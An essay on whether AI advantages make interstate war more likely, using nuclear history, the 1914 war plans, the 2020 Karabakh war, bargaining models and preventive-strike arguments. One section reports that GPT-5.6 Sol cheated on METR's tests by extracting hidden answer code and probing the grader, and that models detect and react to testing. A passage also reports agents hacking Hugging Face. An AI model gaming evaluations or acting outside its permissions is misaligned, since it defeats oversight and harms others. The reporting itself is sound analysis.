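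From 1945 to 2010, pairs of states in which only one side had nuclear weapons fought far more often, relative to their number, than pairs in which neither did. Avey reports in *Tempting Fate* that there were 16 wars between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state in that period, and 19 between states without nuclear weapons. In a world of 190 states, eight of them nuclear, there are 1,456 pairs in which only one side has the bomb and 16,471 in which neither does. But unequal possession of the bomb may not explain the difference. The nuclear states include the United States, Russia and China, which have interests and armies in many places and would probably have fought more wars than most countries anyway.

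Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, tried to allow for such differences. They re-ran the models from another 2009 study, by Robert Rauchhaus, rather than Horowitz's. Rauchhaus's results implied that two nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. In a blog post for the London School of Economics, Bell and Miller (2013) attributed this number to a computational error. Using methods they considered better, they found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. Such states often have other reasons to stay at peace, since most of them are far apart and a conventional war between great powers would be very destructive.

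Pairs of countries in which only one had nuclear weapons had more low-level conflict, but not more wars. Bell and Miller think this is because a state that gets the bomb widens its ambitions and starts disputes with countries it had never fought before. They found little evidence that states rely on the bomb for protection while attacking stronger old enemies.

Even the rise in low-level conflict is in doubt. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) objects that Bell and Miller pooled every possible pair of states, as though pairs with very different histories were comparable. Using methods that allow for these differences, it finds no robust increase, but it does find robust evidence that other states are less likely to target nuclear powers in military disputes. So at most, the statistics link a nuclear gap to more threats and skirmishes, not to more wars.

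The commitment problem suggests that states still working on a bomb are in more danger than states that have one. Sobek, Foster and Robison compared countries and found support for this. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, also found that states with nuclear programmes had more crises, while opponents of states that already had the weapons were more restrained in using violence. However, states in dangerous regions are also the most likely to want a bomb, so some of these crises would have happened without a programme.

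Nuclear weapons may also change the kind of fighting rather than its amount. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) say they think earlier results were mixed because researchers had overlooked indirect conflict. When Atwell and Logan included it, they found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to fight each other indirectly. Nuclear stability can also make conventional war more likely. In Trager's model (2024, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*), conventional war is much less likely when one side would be tempted to strike first with nuclear weapons, presumably because any war might then go nuclear. Making AI less of a threat to nuclear deterrence could therefore leave states freer to fight in other ways.

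The effects of a new weapon may vary too much between states for an average to be useful. Bell (2021), in *Nuclear Reactions*, argues that states use nuclear weapons to pursue goals they already had. South Africa was fighting in Angola when it got nuclear weapons in the late 1970s, and it became more aggressive there because the weapons lowered the risk of Soviet intervention. Britain, which was losing power but faced no serious threat to its territory, used its weapons to reassure allies and to act more independently of the United States. Having the bomb did not stop it from invading Egypt in 1956. If AI works in the same way, what a state wants and whom it fears may be more informative than the size of its lead.

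### The war plans of 1914

In 1914, no great power had a weapon that the others lacked. All of them had machine guns, quick-firing artillery and railways, and the two alliances were fairly evenly matched. But German leaders worried that Russia would later become more powerful than Germany.

Armies misunderstood the new weapons before the First World War. Observers saw machine guns and modern artillery used in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and many concluded that determined infantry could still take a defended position if commanders accepted the losses. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argued in 1984 that this faith in attack made leaders quicker to mobilise and more tempted by preventive war.

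The armies of 1914 did have doctrine. Germany had a detailed plan to defeat France in about six weeks by marching through Belgium, and then to turn on Russia, which would need longer to assemble its forces. The plan required German troops to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days, so mobilisation almost amounted to an attack, and the plan had no earlier step that could serve as a warning. Russian generals had no workable plan for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone. On 1 August the Kaiser briefly believed that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise such a movement.

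In 1961, the historian Fritz Fischer argued instead that German leaders knowingly risked a European war to dominate the continent. If he was right, the plans were only a means to that end. Germany did promise Austria-Hungary its support in early July, weeks before the great powers mobilised, and no railway timetable forced it to. The plans better explain why a crisis in the Balkans became a general war within days, and why leaders who had second thoughts could not act on them. For armed forces now writing rules for AI, 1914 is a warning that detailed doctrine can be worse than none if it leaves political leaders no chance to stop the escalation.

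### The American monopoly and the crises up to 1962

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It did not attack the Soviet Union in those years. Other countries still challenged the United States despite its bombs. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, and China, which had no nuclear weapons, attacked American troops in Korea in 1950.

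Avey explains such behaviour by the drawbacks of using the bomb. A nuclear attack might kill the people it was meant to protect, anger neutral countries or draw new enemies into the war. A state without nuclear weapons can therefore challenge a nuclear power if it keeps the threat small enough that these drawbacks outweigh the benefits of a nuclear attack. In Berlin, Soviet troops closed the roads and railways and left the Americans to decide whether to shoot. Avey adds that a militarily weak challenger has more freedom to act than a strong one because it poses less danger, so wars against nuclear powers should mostly involve opponents with much weaker armies. If this is right, a wide power gap does not guarantee that the weaker state will obey. The quarrel in Berlin arose because American policy towards Germany alarmed Moscow, rather than because of the gap itself.

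Even so, according to Bell, the American lead allowed the United States to take on allies around the world while sending most of its soldiers home. Avey also cites work by Marc Trachtenberg, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who found that the lead brought the country significant benefits in the early crises.

The gap contributed more directly to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union and many more missiles that could reach the other side's territory. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev could close some of that gap quickly and cheaply by putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba. He also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, and historians disagree about which motive mattered more.

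The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was so dangerous mostly because of ignorance and a lack of shared rules. American officials planning an invasion believed there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba. In fact there were about 40,000, and they had short-range nuclear weapons that they could have used against a landing. On 27 October American ships dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of this signal, but the submarine's officers apparently never received it, and they had a nuclear torpedo on board.

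In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, and direct confrontations between them became less frequent. This fits Horowitz's finding that experience calms nuclear states. But Trachtenberg argues that the superpowers had by then more or less settled their dispute over Germany, the main source of trouble between them. The Soviet Union was also building enough well-protected missiles to retaliate after any attack. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known optimist about nuclear weapons, thought the ability to retaliate mattered more than anything leaders might learn, and argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that more nuclear states might even be better. In his view, once everyone can retaliate, "the weak are as strong as the strong", as The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* puts it. The calmer years after 1962 could therefore have come from better understanding,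 a political settlement or the end of the gap in the ability to retaliate, all of which arrived at about the same time.

### Azerbaijan's drones in 2020

In 1994 Armenian forces won a war for Nagorno-Karabakh, a mainly Armenian region inside Azerbaijan, and also held several surrounding districts. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020 and recaptured much of this land in 44 days. The ceasefire gave it more. Over 6,000 people died, most of them soldiers.

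Azerbaijan used Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones to find and hit tanks, guns and air-defence vehicles. It also had Israeli-made loitering munitions, which circle over an area and dive into a target, and some of these can home in on a radar by themselves. Before the main strikes, it flew old, uncrewed biplanes over the front to draw fire from Armenian air defences and reveal their positions. People remotely controlled most of the drones, so this was not a war between AI systems, but it is a fairly recent case in which one side had a new technology in large numbers and the other did not.

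The gap clearly affected how the war went. Armenia had few drones of its own, and many of its air defences were Soviet designs meant for larger and faster aircraft. The gap may also have made war more attractive to Azerbaijan, because drones let it destroy fortified positions while losing fewer soldiers.

Armenian leaders also seem to have misjudged their position. They relied on mountains and prepared defences that had mostly held during four days of fighting in 2016. Their army had not adapted its doctrine, and drone footage showed poorly hidden vehicles and guns, sometimes close together. A lack of legal or ethical rules played no obvious part in starting the war.

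The war can also be explained without the drones. Oil and gas revenue had for years let Azerbaijan spend several times as much on its armed forces as Armenia. Turkey supported Azerbaijan openly, and Russia, Armenia's ally, stayed out of the fighting. Azerbaijan had got none of its land back after 26 years of talks, and border clashes in July 2020 led crowds in Baku, the capital, to demand war. The division of territory still reflected who had been stronger in 1994, and Azerbaijan had threatened to change it by force long before it owned these drones. These conditions explain why there was a war more convincingly than the drones do, but the drones help to explain why it came in 2020 and why Armenia lost so quickly. Even with the drones, Azerbaijani infantry had to fight their way on foot into Shusha, the hilltop town whose capture decided the war.

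### China's bomb in 1964

Cases that did not lead to a crisis or war also matter. In the early 1960s China was working on an atomic bomb, and both superpowers were far stronger. According to the Good Authority post, both considered attacking China first because they thought Mao Zedong was aggressive and fanatical. Mao wanted the bomb because of this gap in power. Avey quotes him saying in 1956 that China could not do without it "if we don't want to be bullied".

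American officials were unsure what China would do with nuclear weapons. Bell describes a 1963 intelligence estimate in which analysts wrote that a small arsenal would probably not change Chinese foreign policy much, then predicted in the next paragraph that China would probably become more assertive. The acting head of the State Department's intelligence bureau added a footnote calling the two statements "somewhat inconsistent".

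Neither superpower attacked China, despite the wide power gap, fear of the new weapon and great uncertainty. In September 1964, President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its bomb the following month. An attack might only have delayed the programme, and a few Chinese bombs would not have much changed the balance of power with the United States. On the day of the test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Its foreign policy arguably became more cautious in the following years, though Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in 1969. Avey counts that fighting as one of at most two small wars ever fought between nuclear powers.

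### How far the comparison with AI goes

Pruet and colleagues think the early Cold War may be the closest historical parallel to the present, but they stress that general-purpose technologies have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Clockmakers built the marine chronometer so that merchant ships could work out their longitude. It also helped European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. The electric telegraph, another civilian invention, let governments direct distant armies almost in real time.

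AI is more like these inventions than like the atomic bomb. It might strengthen a state through better logistics, faster research and a richer economy. If so, research on power transitions, which studies how economies catch up over decades, may be a better guide than research on nuclear weapons. The colonial wars would also be relevant, because countries without those inventions often didn't know how much had changed until the colonizers' ships arrived.

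The bomb also spread slowly, reaching only nine states in 56 years, because the governments that built it kept it to themselves. Companies sell AI to customers abroad or let anyone download it, so many states could acquire it at once. If Horowitz is right that the early years of ownership are the risky ones, dozens of governments might go through them at the same time.

AI is also harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, as Kissinger and Allison noted. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that civilian and military AI often work in exactly the same way, so a country could check a rival's military systems only by looking into its military and economic secrets. When the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, American intelligence knew within weeks because aircraft picked up the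 fallout, but a military breakthrough in AI would leave no comparable trace in the air.

It is unclear when a state should count as having military AI. Researchers can date a country's first nuclear test to the day and measure its experience from that date. With AI, each new generation of models could restart the count, and an army with five years' experience of one system may have had its replacement for only two months.

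## How does a poorly understood tool make states misjudge each other?

Governments may also fail to make a deal because they disagree about who would win a war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, whom Fearon quotes, argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." Political scientists call it *mutual optimism* when both sides expect to do well by fighting. A new tool that nobody understands gives governments many reasons to disagree about who would win.

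Suppose the prize is worth 1 and each state would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Neither state will accept less than it expects to get from a war, which is its estimate of its chance of winning minus 0.1. If both estimate their chance at 0.55, each wants at least 0.45. These add up to 0.9, so they can make a deal and share the remaining 0.1. If both estimate their chance at 0.7, each wants at least 0.6, and no division of the prize can give them that. In general, no deal exists when the two estimates add up to more than 1 plus both states' losses from fighting, which here is 1.2.

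If two enemies each believe they have a 70% chance of winning the same war, at least one of them must be wrong. Small errors do no harm because both sides want to avoid the losses of war. If those losses were smaller, the same errors would matter more. For example, if fighting would lose each side only 3% of the value of what they were disputing, even estimates of 55% each would rule out a deal.

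Larger errors make war more likely even if governments are too gloomy as often as they are too confident. Suppose each side's true chance of winning is 0.5, and each independently guesses too high or too low with equal odds. Both will then guess too high a quarter of the time. If they are off by 0.05, their estimates add up to at most 1.1, and they can always make a deal. If they are off by 0.2, their estimates add up to 1.4 when both guess too high, and they cannot make a deal. A deal is easier when both guess too low, but that does not prevent war when both guess too high.

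The two sides need not be equally confident. Before the 1904 war in which Japan defeated Russia, Fearon writes, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly win, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at 50%. If "almost certainly" means 90%, the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to 140%.

### Can rational governments both be optimistic?

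Fearon gives three reasons why governments might disagree about who would win. Emotion may bias leaders' judgment, for instance if they believe their own speeches about how brave their soldiers are. Analysts may draw different conclusions from the same facts because war is complicated. Or each government may have private information.

According to Fearon, only private information can explain why fully rational states reach different estimates, because perfectly rational people with the same facts should agree. He finds it "entirely plausible" that analysts would disagree about what a new technology will do in battle, but he attributes this to their limited ability to cope with a complex problem. For AI, the cause of a disagreement affects what might help. Governments that disagree about what the same test results mean need better analysis, but better analysis of published results will not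 reveal a system that one of them is hiding.

Some theorists doubt that mutual optimism can make rational states fight. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) considers cases in which war happens only if both sides prefer it to a settlement. Suppose a government expects to win and then sees that its enemy is also eager to fight. The enemy may know something that the government doesn't, so the government should become less confident, and the enemy should reason in the same way. Fey and Ramsay proved that mutual optimism never causes rational states to fight in such cases.

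Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation for War*, replied that this criticism leaves out how beliefs lead to war. For example, a state that does not know how strong its rival is faces a trade-off between risk and return, and may choose to gamble.

For example, suppose state A must make state B a final offer, and B's chance of winning a war depends on an AI system A knows little about. A thinks B's chance is equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.55. If each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting, a weak B would accept 0.35 of the prize and a strong B would insist on 0.45. If A offers 0.45, B accepts either way and A keeps 0.55. If A offers 0.35, it keeps 0.65 when B is weak, but a strong B fights, which leaves A with an expected 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. That averages 0.5, which is less than 0.55, so A offers 0.45.

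Suppose A knows even less, and B's chance of winning could be 0.3 or 0.7. A weak B would accept 0.2, while a strong B would insist on 0.6. Offering 0.6 avoids war but leaves A with only 0.4. Offering 0.2 leaves A with 0.8 if B is weak and a war worth 0.2 if B is strong, or 0.5 on average. A therefore offers 0.2 and accepts an even chance of war. B is no stronger on average than before, but because A is less certain of B's strength, it would have to concede too much to guarantee peace.

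B could try to avoid this by telling A how strong it is, but a weak B would also claim to be strong, so A learns nothing from the claim. Fearon recounts that on 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The German secretary of state had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". He expected a bluff, but Russia did fight.

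A state is more believable when it does something a weaker or less determined state would not dare to do, such as mobilising its army. But this can cause the war it was supposed to prevent. A state that demonstrates how good its AI is may also make it useless as a weapon.

### Weapons that a state cannot show

Unlike tanks, some weapons may stop working once the enemy learns about them, as Green and Long (2017) explain in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*. Their example is the alleged American effort to disable North Korean missiles before launch by electronic and cyber means. If North Korea understood which weaknesses these methods exploited, it could repair them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but a spy ring revealed this to the Soviets, and the Americans took years to recover even part of that ability.

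A secret weapon does not deter a rival who has never heard of it. The rival may not believe a vague description, but a demonstration may let the rival find a defence. An AI that breaks into computer networks has the same weakness. To prove that it could enter an air-defence system, a state might have to use or disclose a flaw in the system, which the rival would then repair.

Concealment by both sides creates mutual optimism. Suppose two equal states each have a secret cyber weapon. Each counts its own weapon but not the other's, so both think they have a 0.7 chance of winning. If both revealed their weapons, they would see that their chances were even. Neither wants to reveal its weapon first, because the other could then repair its networks and keep its own weapon hidden. A perfectly rational government would suspect that its rival was also hiding something, but it would not know how far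 to lower its estimate of its own chances.

States do sometimes reveal such secrets. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that in a long peacetime rivalry, states are more likely to reveal a capability if it could be duplicated and the rival may be unable to respond. When Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released radio intercepts to prove that Moscow was lying. In their earlier essay, Green and Long suggest that the United States could accept exposing this kind of interception because it was not unique and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

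For AI, these two conditions favor opposite choices. A rival can often repair software quickly, which is a reason to keep a flaw secret. But a model that finds thousands of flaws could reveal a few as proof and still have plenty left. A state might therefore find it easier to show that its AI is good at finding flaws in general than that it could switch off a particular radar.

In *Article Review 145*, his review of the 2020 article, Holmes (2020) similarly argues that a state can show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States seems to have managed this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it allegedly fed Soviet spies misleading technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth.

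But rivals may also be misled by how powerful weapons look. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who noticed that Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck, where everyone could see them. American ships kept their missiles inside the hull and looked weaker, though they were better. Similarly, a parade of drones could attract more attention than better software in a data centre.

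Secrecy can even mislead the government that practises it. Green and Long report that players in classified American war games may often not know how a secret weapon works and have to trust that it does. One wargamer called such weapons "magic pixie dust". Holmes adds that a system may work badly or not at all if its users have never practised with it in realistic conditions. A state that hides its AI from its own officers may therefore overestimate both its own strength and how much its rival fears it.

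### What a test can tell an outsider

A state that wanted to be open about its AI might still be unable to say how good the AI was. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of it are often imprecise and sometimes badly wrong.

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the method. METR gives a model more than a hundred coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then calculates the length of task the model can complete half the time.

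GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out how METR would test its work. The model's score depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
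| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of them robust. METR also had help that no foreign intelligence service could expect. OpenAI gave it access to the model and the model's unedited reasoning, and answered questions about its own safety practices.

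METR concluded from other test scores that OpenAI shared, and from the long-term trend, that the model was not far ahead of the best models of its time. An informed expert would therefore be less uncertain than the three numbers suggest. But METR needed private information from OpenAI to narrow the range, and it was measuring software work, not the ability to win a battle.

Two governments could read METR's post and disagree about it without either hiding anything. A general who needs reliable software to plan supply routes would count a model's cheating as failure. The head of a unit that breaks into enemy networks might see the cheating as an ability to find unexpected ways around barriers, and wonder if the highest figure was more accurate. Fearon attributes this kind of disagreement to a complicated world.

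Rendall and colleagues say that leading AI systems can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test it was taking. A rival's officials could therefore study every published score and still not know how the model would behave in a war.

Older weapons were sometimes hard to assess too. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials badly underestimated the Soviet force on the island, though they knew what they were trying to count. With AI, even METR's careful testers had to decide what should count as success before they could measure it.

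### The hope of a quick victory

In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon offers a reason why leaders who know so little about AI might be optimistic rather than afraid. He thinks wars often occur when an aggressor believes it can win quickly and fairly easily, and that this belief is often based partly on a new technology. The aggressor believes it has the technology first and attacks before its enemy catches up.

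O'Hanlon writes that Germany trusted its railways and armaments industry in 1914 and lost the war four years later. Airpower theorists between the world wars expected bombing to terrorise populations into giving up, but it failed to do so in Britain or Germany. The United States wrongly expected helicopters and bombers to defeat the Viet Cong. In 2003 it hoped that precision weapons would make Iraq a "cakewalk". It overthrew Saddam Hussein quickly, but the war went on. O'Hanlon worries that AI could similarly tempt leaders by seeming to offer a quick way to kill or cut off the enemy's leadership.

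These examples show that leaders have repeatedly expected too much of new weapons, but not how often such expectations cause wars. O'Hanlon starts from wars that happened, mostly ones that went badly, so he leaves out governments that had a new weapon and a hopeful plan but stayed at peace. He accepts that rapid victories happen, and Azerbaijan's in 2020 was one. In some of his cases, technology was also only one reason for leaders' optimism. For example, he suggests that Vladimir Putin expected an easy war in Ukraine in 2022 because he had taken Crimea so easily in 2014.

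Still, his argument fills a gap in the theory. Poor measurement can lead governments to overestimate or underestimate their new weapons, but a government that feels weak tends to give way or wait, while one that feels strong may attack. Governments that overestimated their weapons will therefore be overrepresented among those that start wars, even if overestimates are no more common than underestimates. If generals and companies also have reasons to praise their own AI, overestimates will be more common to begin with.

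### Would a faster race be safer?

If confusion about AI is dangerous, it might be better to get through the confusing period quickly. Two contributors to the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues disagree about this. RAND, an American research institute, published the volume with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, when everyone expects something powerful but nobody knows how close their rivals are to building it. When states cannot tell whether a rival's preparations are defensive, they tend to assume the worst and arm themselves, which alarms the rival. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers' deep uncertainty about each other led to repeated crises. She expects AGI in 15 to 30 years, and systems that partly resemble it sooner. She argues that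 fast progress that others can see would be safer than a long period of secrecy.

Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, thinks the speed itself is the problem, because people in a hurry cut corners. Companies had sometimes kept a finished model for months before releasing it, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers only days or weeks. He accepts that testing had become more efficient, but argues that if that fully explained the change, companies would be fixing more of the known faults before release. He expects the same habits to have worse consequences as armed forces adopt AI. One is a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and do great harm before any human understands what is happening. The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

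Part of the disagreement is about timing. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, Kreps's ambiguous period will be short whether or not governments hurry, and asking them to go faster would mainly add to the risks he describes.

A faster AI race leaves fewer years in which a crisis could catch governments unprepared, but it also makes their knowledge go out of date sooner. Brundage points out that the situation in AI can change within weeks or months. An intelligence report on a rival's AI could be wrong by the time a president reads it. Neither Kreps nor Brundage offers a way to measure which effect on misjudgement is larger.

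Kreps's case depends on what she calls a moderate level of transparency. Companies could keep their designs and data secret, but leading governments and rival companies could still follow progress through published tests, the scale of computing and similar signs. Brundage also expects intermediate transparency, in which outsiders can roughly estimate a country's computing power but may not know who really controls it.

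Events in 2026 gave Kreps some support. METR published results unfavorable to OpenAI, including the finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In August, OpenAI and METR both published reports on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite both reports, along with an incident report from Britain's AI Security Institute. A foreign government could learn a good deal from such documents.

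However, much of this openness depends on the companies' consent. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it did not change its conclusions and understood the review to be about confidential information. But it adds that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on such information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits on their strongest cyber tools also kept most governments from examining them.

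Kreps recognises that openness may not last under competition. If one state reveals its progress and another does not, the open one may lose out, so both have a reason to hide their progress. She replies that states could increase transparency in small steps that others can verify. That might work for chips and energy use, but it would be harder for a military AI whose value depends on secrecy.

The METR result suggests a deeper problem, since even good access did not produce a reliable number. A government may see a rival's test scores clearly and have no idea what they mean for a war, so visibility may not resolve ambiguity in the way Kreps suggests.

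### Could AI help governments to judge better?

AI may also give leaders better information. Rendall and colleagues write that AGI could help monitor arms-control agreements and avoid some of the emotions and mental limits that distort human decisions. Kreps suggests that AI could forecast the economic damage from sanctions, or warn leaders that a blockade might cause trouble at home. Rival governments would keep their own systems but could agree on common ways to test them and set out their assumptions.

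Kreps notes critics' complaint that AI makes writing and art more uniform, and argues that such uniformity would be useful in a crisis. If two hostile governments received similar forecasts, they would have less to disagree about. This would mainly help when analysts have the same facts but draw different conclusions.

The forecasts might help even when they are wrong. Suppose a model gives one government a 0.8 chance of winning when its true chance is 0.5. If both governments believe the forecast, their estimates still add up to 1, so they can make a deal, though an unfair one. A shared mistake about the losses from war is more dangerous. If both sides believe a forecast that the war will be short and cause few losses, they have less reason to settle.

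Similar forecasts would not reveal secrets, because each side would still give the model only what it knew. Better intelligence-gathering could reveal some. In the earlier example, if A's AI could discover how strong B was, A would offer exactly enough to avoid war. But if the AI gap gives B the better intelligence, A still has to guess B's strength and may guess wrong.

AI can also make intelligence worse. Rendall and colleagues worry that leaders in a crisis could face huge streams of AI-generated data with little time to check it. Other states or groups could use AI to spread lies that make both sides more suspicious. Kreps herself warns that even rare AI errors could add up over a chain of decisions, and that governments might treat a model's answer as neutral truth. Experiments can test whether commanders trust such advice too much.

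Secret cyberattacks could make a state misjudge its own strength particularly badly. Rendall and colleagues describe a state that enters a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already broken into its systems. Its generals would count their missiles and aircraft correctly but overestimate how many would work.

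## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI lead or to keep its own?

A government may judge today's balance of power correctly and still attack because it fears the balance will shift against it, as the declining state did in the strait example. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether a state might start such a war to gain AGI's advantages for itself or to deny them to a rival. They worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

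In his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes the four variables that they consider most important: how a government expects the balance of power to shift, how well a preventive attack would work, what it would cost, and whether the government thinks that conflict with the rival is coming anyway. That conflict need not involve fighting, since the rival might become strong enough to make excessive demands. The last variable also explains why Britain would not bomb an American data centre, even if British leaders were certain that the United States was about to pull far ahead, because they don't expect it to turn on them.

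Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival will get AGI first and use it against the government, which would then lose 60% of what it values. If an attack now has a 50% chance of preventing this, it saves an average of 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 9%, of what the government values. If the attack also has a 12.5% chance of starting a nuclear war that destroys everything, the expected loss exceeds the 9% gain, so the government holds back. If the chance of nuclear war is only 5%, the expected loss is smaller than the gain, so the government attacks.

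The first three numbers are multiplied together, so a low value for any of them is enough to prevent an attack. A government would attack only if it believed that AGI was near, that the rival would abuse it, and that bombing or hacking could stop it, and if it also found the risk of escalation tolerable. This helps explain how a preventive war could be conceivable but unlikely.

According to the passages Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. If companies and armies take years to absorb new AI, a state that falls behind has time to catch up and less reason to panic.

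Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments about AI. Officials who know little about it cannot prepare for it, but those who become convinced that it will decide which states survive have more reason to attack. Keeping officials ignorant is a poor solution, since they might then first learn how powerful AI is during a crisis.

### Why the leader might be the one to attack

The state with AGI would be the more likely attacker, even though the state without it has more to fear. Before anyone has AGI, the state that is behind must decide whether to risk a war over a technology that may never work. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do. Its AGI might also help it find the rival's laboratories, break into their networks and defend against retaliation.

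| Possible attacker | Chance that the rival gets AGI and uses it against the attacker | Share of what it values that it would lose | Chance that an attack prevents this | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State without AGI, before anyone has it | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 9% |
| State with a monopoly on AGI | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 16% |
| The same state, once the know-how has spread | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 6.4% |

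With a one in eight risk of nuclear war, only the state in the middle row would attack. It has less to lose than the state without AGI, but it is much surer that it will lose it. (The numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the result.)

The last row is a reason to doubt that a monopoly on AGI would lead to war, because bombing a data centre would not destroy know-how abroad. If rivals are only a few months behind, the monopoly may end before a government agrees on a plan to protect it. The United States did not attack to preserve its monopoly on the atomic bomb, even though that monopoly lasted four years.

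The public debate in Washington also includes attacking a rival to keep it from getting AGI first. *Quick Luddite Notes*, by the blogger ludditus, quotes a South China Morning Post report on Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Stokes said that US agencies should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures to stop China from reaching AGI first, including military strikes on Chinese data centres. He had in mind a surprise breakthrough that brought China to AGI, or close to it, before the United States.

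China has its own reasons not to attack a country that is ahead in AI. In the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because they expect China to be better at using it. They would then want to steal American research rather than destroy it. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI owned by a private American company.

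### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Eric Schmidt had complained that there was no theory of deterrence for AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), he proposed one, "mutual assured AI malfunction", with Dan Hendrycks, who works on AI safety, and Alexandr Wang, an AI entrepreneur. Under their proposal, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI alone. Each state would expect this and so would not try. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes the idea as an analogue of mutually assured destruction.

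The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run (the long computation that produces a model) to firing missiles at a data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think it would be easy enough that the superpowers already live under this kind of deterrence, whether or not they realise it.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford summarizes others' argument that the first state with superintelligence could use it to build still better AI, strengthen its cyber weapons and speed up military research, until it had a decisive strategic advantage even over nuclear powers. They conclude that China would rather risk a war than let the United States gain that advantage.

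*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, breaks the argument into three claims. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The second is that China will therefore sabotage American AI or threaten to. The third is that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. The argument needs all three, so someone who gave each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole argument only about a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

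The third claim seems especially doubtful. A president might respond to an attack on the country's data centres by moving them underground and speeding up the work, and many voters would demand that the government hit back.

#### Would anyone notice a bid for dominance?

Nobody could overlook a nuclear attack, so nuclear deterrence has never depended on noticing a subtle change. To deter a rival's bid for AI dominance, a state has to recognise the bid while there is still time to stop it. That is difficult because outsiders can hardly tell military AI from civilian AI. Miles Brundage points out in Kreps and colleagues that a country may also run its data centres abroad, and that better algorithms let it get more out of the same chips.

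Even good spies would raise many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose 5 of every 100 large training runs are such bids, and spies recognise 90% of them but mistake 10% of the ordinary runs for bids. For every 100 runs, the spies would raise about 14 alarms, of which fewer than 5 would be real. A state that sabotaged a rival at every alarm would be wrong about two times in three, and the rival would learn that even harmless work gets sabotaged.

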